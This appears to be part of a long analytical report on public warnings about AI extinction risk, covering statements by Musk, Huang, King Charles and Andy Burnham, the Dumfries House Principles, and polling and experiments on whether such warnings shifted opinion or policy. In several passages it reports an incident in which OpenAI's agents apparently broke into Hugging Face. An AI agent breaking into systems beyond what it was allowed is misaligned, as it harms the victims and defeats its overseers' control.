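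Musk had been warning about AI for twelve years, but his business interests had changed a great deal. He ran no AI laboratory when he spoke to the governors in 2017. He incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date of the pause letter, so he was already preparing to compete with OpenAI when he signed the letter asking it to pause. He announced xAI publicly that July.

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Elon Musk called AI "one of the biggest threats to humanity" because people would for the first time face something far more intelligent than themselves, Women's Weekly reported. In March 2024 he told the Abundance Summit, a technology conference in California, that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of AI ending humanity at about 10% or 20%. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was only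 20%.

These figures are guesses, and the small difference between the last two doesn't show that Musk had become more worried. A 20% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 1.6 billion deaths on average, yet he thought the likely benefits outweighed the danger and kept building. When xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

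In September 2026 he backed Amodei's call for slower development. On the 15th, Fortune reported that he was living in an Airstream trailer to oversee xAI's biggest expansion yet.

Musk can defend this combination with the argument he gave the governors about companies that hold back alone. Someone who believes that argument may sensibly race while asking for rules to end the race. But any company can say this as long as no rules exist. The best evidence that Musk means it is still his support for California's 2024 bill, which would have applied to his own models. The best evidence against his sincerity is that xAI trails the leading laboratories and would have time to catch up if they had to wait. People suspected him of the same motive in 2023.

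### Huang's reassurance

Long before Coxon's post, in June 2025, Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He accused Amodei of thinking AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this.

On 14 September 2026, Huang took a phone call from President Trump on stage at the All-In Summit, an event run by the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Trump had called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax that day. The day before, in Ireland, he had described people who wanted to slow AI down as a negative force, according to Stan (2026) in *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears*.

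Huang's commercial interest is simpler than Amodei's. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every laboratory in the race, and would probably sell fewer if the laboratories trained new models more slowly. *King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2026) put the company's worth at $5 trillion. People who dismiss Amodei's warning because he might profit from it have at least as much reason to dismiss Huang's reassurance.

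We can't tell who is right from either man's financial interests. Huang may sincerely believe that the danger is small, and someone who believed that would be more likely to build a company like Nvidia. But his knowledge of chips gives him no special insight into whether a laboratory can control a model more capable than its staff.

### Taking the danger seriously without trusting the industry

Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group that campaigns against the use of AI for surveillance and warfare, rejected both Trump's answer and the executives'. Its director, Evan Greer, published a statement on 14 September titled *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026).

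Greer wrote that the public can't trust the AI industry to regulate itself, or "really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say". She thought people should still believe them when they call their technology dangerous. She called the executives' belief that they are the best people to write AI policy for humanity "horseshit". She wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts, researchers, civil society and the communities that AI affects most, and to write strict rules that cover harm already done as well as future harm.

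She separates two questions that Sacks and Trump treated as one, whether AI is dangerous and who should decide what to do about it. A chemical company may be right that its factory could explode and still be a bad choice to write the fire code. It will know which precautions cost it little and its competitors a lot, and it has no reason to propose any that would close its factory.

People who can't trust anything else the executives say could fairly ask why they should believe them about the danger. Greer could answer that the case doesn't rest on the executives' word. Hinton left Google before he gave his warnings, and outside researchers had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. But independent experts often depend on the companies for access to the newest models, so regulators who stopped listening to the industry would know less about what they were regulating. Regulators can demand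 the industry's evidence by law, and they need it more than the industry's opinions.

She also wanted rules that neither undermine open-source models nor entrench the largest companies, which is harder to achieve. Open models reduce the dominance of a few big firms, but California's 2024 bill could not reach downloaded copies. If advanced models are as dangerous as she was willing to believe, lawmakers may have to choose between keeping the strongest ones closed and preserving competition in the industry.

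Greer ended by using the word "existential" broadly, writing that unregulated AI threatens "human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself". Kamala Harris had used the word in a similar way in 2023. This broader meaning let Greer, a campaigner against surveillance, ask Congress to act without first deciding how likely extinction is.

### The King's speech at Dumfries House

On 17 September, Huang joined other AI leaders whom King Charles III had invited to Dumfries House, a country house in Ayrshire, Scotland, that the King uses as a base for his charity. About 30 executives, policymakers and researchers took part, including Hassabis, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, people from Anthropic, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan and an adviser to the Pope. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks on international affairs, ran the discussions.

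The King had not called the meeting in response to Coxon, since Stan (2026), in *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for*, described the plans on 8 September, the same day as Coxon's post. Stan also relayed a royal official's assurance that Charles would listen rather than give his views. The King's interest went back further. In November 2025, at a prize ceremony for engineers, he had handed Huang, the head of Nvidia, a copy of the message he recorded for the Bletchley summit two years earlier, which suggests that he still cared about it.

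King Charles had spoken of AI's "significant risks" in 2023, as LBC reported in *King warns of urgent need to ‘combat significant risks of powerful AI’* (2023). He now said it was urgent to consider "the existential dangers of such technologies falling into the wrong hands", and asked, "Surely, we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late?"

The danger Charles called existential was therefore misuse by people. He came closer to the researchers' fear in the previous sentence, where he said AI's creators were warning that it "risks developing darker capacities – perhaps even to take life". That sounds like a machine acting by itself, but he was reporting their warning and did not develop the idea. His question about "means of control" could refer to either danger. Gioino (2026), in *King Charles III holds court with AI’s biggest players*, read the question as a warning that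 it could soon be too late to rein in the technology.

The executives in the room could accept the King's first danger, that AI falls into the wrong hands, without admitting that their own work was the problem. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic could present themselves as the right hands, and promise to guard their models well and choose their customers carefully. Good security is not enough if a model may act against its makers' wishes, because the makers themselves may lose control of it.

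He also said that people who value humanity's "vital moral component" were anxiously seeking the executives' reassurance "that we will not lose control of our destiny, or our souls". Stan (2026), in *We will not lose control of our destiny*, noted that the executives made no public commitment to change anything. Hassabis said artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, was a few years away, and Friar called for joint work on safety. The delegates did agree to consider whether shared principles could guide AI's future.

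### Ten principles and no signatures

The Ditchley Foundation published those principles on 4 December, after confidential talks through the autumn, and Charles held a reception at Buckingham Palace to mark the occasion. The Times called the result the "Machina Carta", after the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215. The comparison is too generous to the new text, because the companies helped to write the limits on themselves.

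The first of the ten Dumfries House Principles describes AI as "an essential engine of human progress", and the second adds that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". According to the others, AI must serve people and the environment, and it should be safe, honest and transparent by design, create fulfilling work and widen access to education. They also call for those who hold power over AI to answer for what they do, and for society to share its benefits and burdens fairly. The principles apply to machines in the physical world as well as to software.

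The drafters attached practical implications to each principle. They say people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions about health, justice, education and security, and that children and vulnerable adults need special protection from manipulation. They also warn that companies may lose the political support they need if they build data centres without involving local people or damage the environment. These details come from Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which states plainly that the rules are not legally binding.

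Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that the guidelines ask developers to address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", and insist on permanent human control because the "stakes are ultimate". The principle itself requires only human accountability where stakes are ultimate, which is narrower than control because a chief executive can be fully accountable for a system that nobody is able to stop.

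The phrase "prudence at the frontier" comes closest to the slowdown that Amodei wanted, but it doesn't specify how fast development should go. Huang's company and Anthropic could both contribute to the text because prudence can mean a 90-day wait to one of them and another round of testing to the other.

It is also unclear whether anyone has promised to follow the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, citing the BBC. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers only to "participants" from those companies and Amazon. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, found no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. "Participants" is the safer description because it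 comes from the principles' publisher. Campaigners may still cite the principles against a company that ignores them, but the company could reply that its staff attended some meetings and did not sign anything.

The foundation wanted to offer values and limits against which companies and governments could judge their choices, as Constantin (2026) explained in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. It did not intend to design a system of regulation. It also left open what AI might ultimately become, and so did not address whether anyone should build superintelligence.

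George Osborne welcomed the principles on behalf of OpenAI, saying that those who build AI must ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress" and that people stay in charge. Osborne ran Britain's finances as chancellor from 2010 to 2016 and now leads OpenAI's work with national governments, so he was speaking for a company that hopes to sell to the people he used to work with. He may believe what he said, but his statement is better treated as a company's promise than as a statesman's.

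Hassabis said that researchers need "the time and space to get the science right", that the time left for this was shrinking, and that safety and security research needed ten times as many resources and people. Google could pay for much of that increase from its own budget, so his demand is easier to test than most.

Stuart Russell, who had co-written the 2014 article with Stephen Hawking, also welcomed the principles, but he told the BBC that companies could not keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. He pointed to recent cyberattacks and to warnings that AI may soon undermine the encryption that protects online data. He also criticised governments for using incentives to attract AI companies while those companies warned about their own products. His criticism is similar to Greer's, and the confidential drafting partly supports it, although academics and civil society groups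 took part as well as companies.

Charles said the text could never be the final word and that there was "little time to lose" in putting it into practice. But he also told his guests, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), that "the decisions will remain ours; the consequences will remain ours". He had asked the executives for reassurance on that point in September, and nothing they had published since guaranteed it.

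### Burnham wants an agreement between governments

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, attended the reception. Four days earlier, on 30 November, he had told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it and that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". Charles had mostly left it to others to warn that humans might lose control of AI.

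Unlike the King, Burnham can put a bill before Parliament, but the plan he described to the committee was international. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, and he wants its leaders to approve a global agreement on AI when they meet in Manchester in November 2027. "We are drawing that line in the sand today," he said, referring to the principle that humans must remain in control.

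He has also warned that waiting until that summit would be too slow, Thesis9 noted, citing Politico. He will therefore need some governments to act sooner. The G20 is a promising place to start because it brings together the two countries that matter most, which no British law could do. But its members decide by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. Burnham will need President Trump to agree, and Trump told foreign leaders eleven days before the committee hearing that America opposes "any form of robust regulation".

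## Did the statements change public opinion or policy?

In 2016 Barack Obama could still joke about the danger that AI would escape human control. Andy Burnham later warned a parliamentary committee about the same danger. This change does not by itself show that the warnings made in the years between had an effect. A warning can draw attention to a danger, convince people that the danger is real, or lead a government to act, and any of these can happen without the others. For example, a voter may read a dozen articles about AI and extinction and believe none of them, and legislators may regulate AI because they are worried about jobs rather than extinction.

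The order of events can't prove any of the three, because the statements always coincided with other events. OpenAI released GPT-4 just before the pause letter. In 2026, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon's post, the executives' appeals and Trump's reply all came within eight weeks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* raises this problem against critics who say that talk of extinction drove interest and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT drove the interest, which then made more people worry. The same problem applies to the claim that the statements made the public afraid.

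### More articles, and slightly more alarming ones

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) examined 5,846 articles that mentioned AI or ChatGPT, published on popular English-language news sites in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The share in which software found at least one word suggesting danger, such as "risk", "harm" or "safe", rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it.

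Over the same period, the number of articles about AI rose about tenfold. Together, the two figures imply that roughly twelve times as many articles mentioned danger. Nearly all of that increase came from the growth in AI coverage as a whole, because the share of articles that mentioned danger rose only a little.

The researchers counted every kind of danger, so an article about faked videos counted as much as one about extinction. In one of their categories, fewer than half the passages named AI as part of the danger. The study period ended at about the time the 22-word statement appeared, so it covers the reaction to the pause letter but not to the statement.

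Researchers who studied the earlier warnings found no general turn against AI. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites one study that found mostly positive coverage across several news organisations from 1956 to 2018, and another that found a growing critical tone in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. In 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who played down the danger in 2015, reported that thirty years of coverage in *The New York Times* had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but that worries about losing control of AI had grown in recent years. That growth coincided with Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings, but also with rapid progress in AI.

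Counts of how often newspapers or parliaments mentioned AI extinction specifically are hard to find. They would also need careful reading, because mentions by critics of the subject add to the total. For example, *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". A search for "AI doomsday" would include that editorial in the count.

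### Concern about extinction fell and then recovered

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI is rare. The most useful series on extinction is from the polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the first survey, on 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The pause letter had appeared less than two weeks earlier, so the series has no data from before the open letters and can't show how Hawking's and Musk's earlier statements affected opinion.

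Interviewers had also mentioned the letter's fears of "profound risks" just before asking about extinction, which might have made people more anxious. YouGov therefore ran a second survey days later without that cue, and first let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. Ten per cent said so, but 46% were again concerned.

YouGov (2023) put the figure at 43% in November 2023. MarketingProfs reported a drop to 36% a year later. YouGov (2025) recorded a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, and YouGov (2026) found 45% in spring 2026.

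| Date of survey | Very or somewhat concerned | What had happened in the months before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | GPT-4 and the pause letter |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | The 22-word statement and the Bletchley summit |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% | Gavin Newsom's veto and the presidential election |
| March 2025 | 37% | The Paris summit |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% | *AI 2027* and JD Vance's interview about it |
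| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% | The call for a prohibition and the Pro-Human AI Declaration |

Concern had fallen slightly by November 2023, although the heads of the leading laboratories had signed a statement about extinction risk that May. If the statements had driven these answers, concern should have risen. The clearest rise came in the spring of 2025, several months before the call to prohibit superintelligence. Surveys of this size each have a margin of error of about four points, so a six-point rise is only just larger than chance would explain.

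People were becoming gloomier about AI in general at that time. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society badly rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Gallup (2026) found a similar dip and recovery in the share who said AI does more harm than good, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Fear of extinction seems to rise and fall with people's opinion of AI as a whole, which depends on their jobs, their children's schools and the products they use as well as on warnings.

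YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Liberals may have believed the warnings more readily, or they may have come to distrust an industry whose leaders had moved closer to Trump. The figures fit both explanations. But they are evidence against the idea that the warnings alarmed everyone, since conservatives heard them too and barely changed their answers.

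### "Could threaten" and "will end"

In August 2023 YouGov asked registered voters a different question. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Three months later, only 43% of adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race.

The two samples were not identical, but the wording is the most likely reason for such a large gap. Someone can agree that AI "could someday" be a threat while thinking that the threat is remote or may never come true. To answer the second question, people had to say whether they were concerned about AI actually causing the end of humanity.

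On 30 September 2026, after Coxon's warning, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. That was 28 points above YouGov's 45% from the spring. But three-quarters of voters had already accepted a similar statement in 2023, which suggests that most of the apparent increase comes from Quinnipiac's use of the word "could".

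Quinnipiac repeated one question from March in its poll after the September warnings. Fifty-three per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The question is about daily life rather than extinction, but it is one of the few fair comparisons of opinion before and after the warnings.

Journalists were less careful. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity. The same week, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) put the share who saw such a danger at 63%, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. People can see a moderate risk without being terrified, and the "now" in Landymore's title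 implies a change over time, which a single poll can't show.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The survey ran between 24 and 28 September, two weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Without an earlier answer to the same question, this survey can't show whether Trump or Coxon changed public opinion either.

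### How high the danger ranks

People can also believe that AI might end humanity without making it a priority. In YouGov's second survey of April 2023, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction. Two-thirds of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons and the same share about world war, compared with 53% for a pandemic, 52% for climate change, 46% for AI and 42% for an act of God. A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion, which suggests that people will express some concern about almost anything a pollster mentions.

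In the same survey, the pollsters also asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race before naming any cause, and 43% said they were concerned. That is lower than the 46% who were concerned about AI causing it, although anyone with that fear must logically also fear the end of humanity. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more convincing than the general claim that contains it. The films that Hillary Clinton and James Cameron talked about tell a specific story of this kind.

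Two years after the 22-word statement compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction. They chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%) more often than AI.

More people want AI kept under human control than fear of extinction would suggest. In the September 2026 AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers. The Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) includes an interview with a Minnesota truck driver whose greatest worry was self-driving lorries on the motorway he works on. He and Coxon could both answer that AI is developing too fast.

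Americans are also more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting by themselves, by 52% to 33% in a Quinnipiac poll. King Charles's warning about AI in the wrong hands was therefore closer to the public's view than Coxon's was.

Support for a halt depends heavily on which other choices a poll offers. In the poll released with the 2025 statement, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was safe, or none ever. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as one of four choices, 47% chose it. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

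### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts individual readers from AI's present harms, as critics had claimed in 2023. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), describes three experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

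The researchers divided participants into four groups. The first read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to human existence, the second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, the third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

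The headlines about existential risk modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, but that result was too uncertain to rely on.

If the critics were right, the same headlines should have lowered concern about present harms. In the first experiment, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In the second, participants rated present harms as less important by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and after they corrected for the chance that some of so many tests would look significant by luck, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment,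 the effect was close to zero and slightly positive.

This is therefore fairly strong evidence that reading a few frightening headlines does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of ten years of such headlines, because participants saw five headlines once and answered straight afterwards. They also came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and may follow the news more or less closely than other people.

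Participants thought existential risks were much less likely than present harms but, oddly, rated the two about equally for how much they would matter if they happened. Someone picturing the death of everyone alive would surely rate that far above a biased hiring program. People may hear "existential" much as Kamala Harris used it, as a word for anything very serious.

Hoes and Gilardi also studied readers, whereas many critics worried about ministers, funders and editors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. The record of governments is mixed. In America, attention to both concerns rose with Joe Biden's order and fell when Trump revoked it. In Britain, however, the renamed AI Security Institute stopped studying bias but kept studying loss of control, as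 the critics had feared.

### Famous names and a real break-in

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which different groups hear the same warning about extinction from a celebrity, a politician, a scientist or an executive. YouGov came closest in its second survey of April 2023, when it randomly split 1,000 people into three groups and asked each about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% in the group given no explanation, 61% in the group told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter, and 60% in the group also given the critics' view.

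With about 330 people in each group, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance. If the signatories had an effect, it was small, and most people who supported a pause would have done so without hearing of them.

In the summer of 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups of liberals and conservatives, who turned dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced this argument with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and both liberals and conservatives found the danger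 plausible.

This was a small exercise without random assignment, and the consultants changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, so they can't be sure the break-in made the difference. But the result is believable. Only 24% of Americans in Quinnipiac's survey had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and a listener who distrusts Altman can still accept that OpenAI's agents broke into another company. In a discussion published by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make voters care more about AI and worried that "the answer to that question is a crisis".

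The groups also supported the six policies that Engagious described, such as mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for AI rules without first persuading people that AI could cause extinction.

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about something other than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warning of extinction is a poor way to mobilise people, who avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that jobs, relationships and mental health worked better. The lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI rules, so they were looking for effective messages rather than testing whether the warnings are true.

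The closest evidence on celebrities' influence comes from other subjects. *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?* (Garthwaite and Moore, 2013) compared counties where Oprah Winfrey's magazine and book club choices sold well with counties where they sold poorly, and estimated that her support brought Obama about a million votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries. *Do celebrity endorsements matter?* (Desai and Jena, 2016) found that American women took 64% more tests for harmful BRCA gene mutations in the weeks after Angelina Jolie wrote about her own test and double mastectomy, but the overall rate of mastectomies did not change.

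Celebrities can evidently get many people to act. But Winfrey's viewers had trusted her recommendations for years, Jolie was describing her own body, and both pointed to something a person could do in an afternoon. Prince Harry has no comparable experience of superintelligence, and readers who agree with him can do little except sign a petition. Jolie's case may be the better guide to his influence, because she led many people to ask about a danger without changing how many had the operation.

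### From statement to decision

A document that connects a warning to a decision is better evidence of influence on policy than timing alone. Even then, officials may cite a warning to justify a decision they had already made. The table gives the best-documented link and the main rival explanation for each of seven cases.

| Decision | Best link to a statement | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI safety summit, announced in June 2023 | The press release mentioned the experts' warning of a week earlier | Rishi Sunak had already discussed cooperation with company heads in May |
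| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Biden said that scientists had told him AI might overtake human thinking | ChatGPT, pressure from civil rights groups and regret over social media |
| The panel behind the *International AI Safety Report* | Ursula von der Leyen proposed a panel straight after reading out the 22-word statement | Climate science offered a ready model for any disputed risk |
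| The passage on control in the EU's AI Act, 2024 | Legislators copied a phrase from the Bletchley declaration | They had begun rules for general-purpose models before the 22-word statement |
| California's SB 1047, passed and vetoed in 2024 | The organiser of the 22-word statement co-sponsored it | Legislators could support it because of weapons and cyberattacks alone |
| The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026 | Ted Lieu had signed the 22-word statement | OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier |
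| The White House accord, September 2026 | Trump had answered the warnings in public two weeks earlier | The break-in, public unease and an approaching election |

The case that the statements had influence is strongest for the summit and the scientific panel. Sunak would probably have done something about AI anyway, because he wanted Britain to lead in the technology, but he might have held a meeting about investment instead, as Emmanuel Macron largely did in Paris. The 22-word statement gave him a reason to put safety first, one the public had already heard.

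Politicians who discussed the danger did not always accept it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords judged fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The Lords took this position only months after the Bletchley summit, though they did not rule out a catastrophe.

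Most of the links in the table involve scientists and company heads. If the famous signatories helped by attracting press coverage, that influence would not appear in official documents.

Newsom's decisions in September 2024 are the best test of what celebrities can achieve by asking directly. He signed the bills performers wanted to protect them against digital copies, but vetoed SB 1047, which they had also supported. On digital copies, performers had a union, first-hand knowledge and an obvious injury, while on SB 1047 they were repeating other people's concerns. The large technology companies also fought SB 1047 much harder than they fought the performers' bills.

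The Kill Switch Act is harder to credit to any statement. Lieu had worried about extinction since at least 2023, so the 22-word statement may have reflected a belief he already held rather than caused it. He introduced the bill that week because of the break-in, but his earlier concern may explain why he had a bill ready. A politician who had never thought about the danger might have treated the incident as an ordinary hacking case.

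Better evidence exists, but most of it is still private. Ministers' papers and officials' emails would show whether anyone proposed a summit before the warning appeared, and what Biden's advisers told him about it. The public can request records from Biden's White House starting in January 2030, although the law lets a president withhold confidential advice for up to twelve years. Britain normally sends government files to its National Archives after twenty years, so Sunak's should arrive in about 2043.
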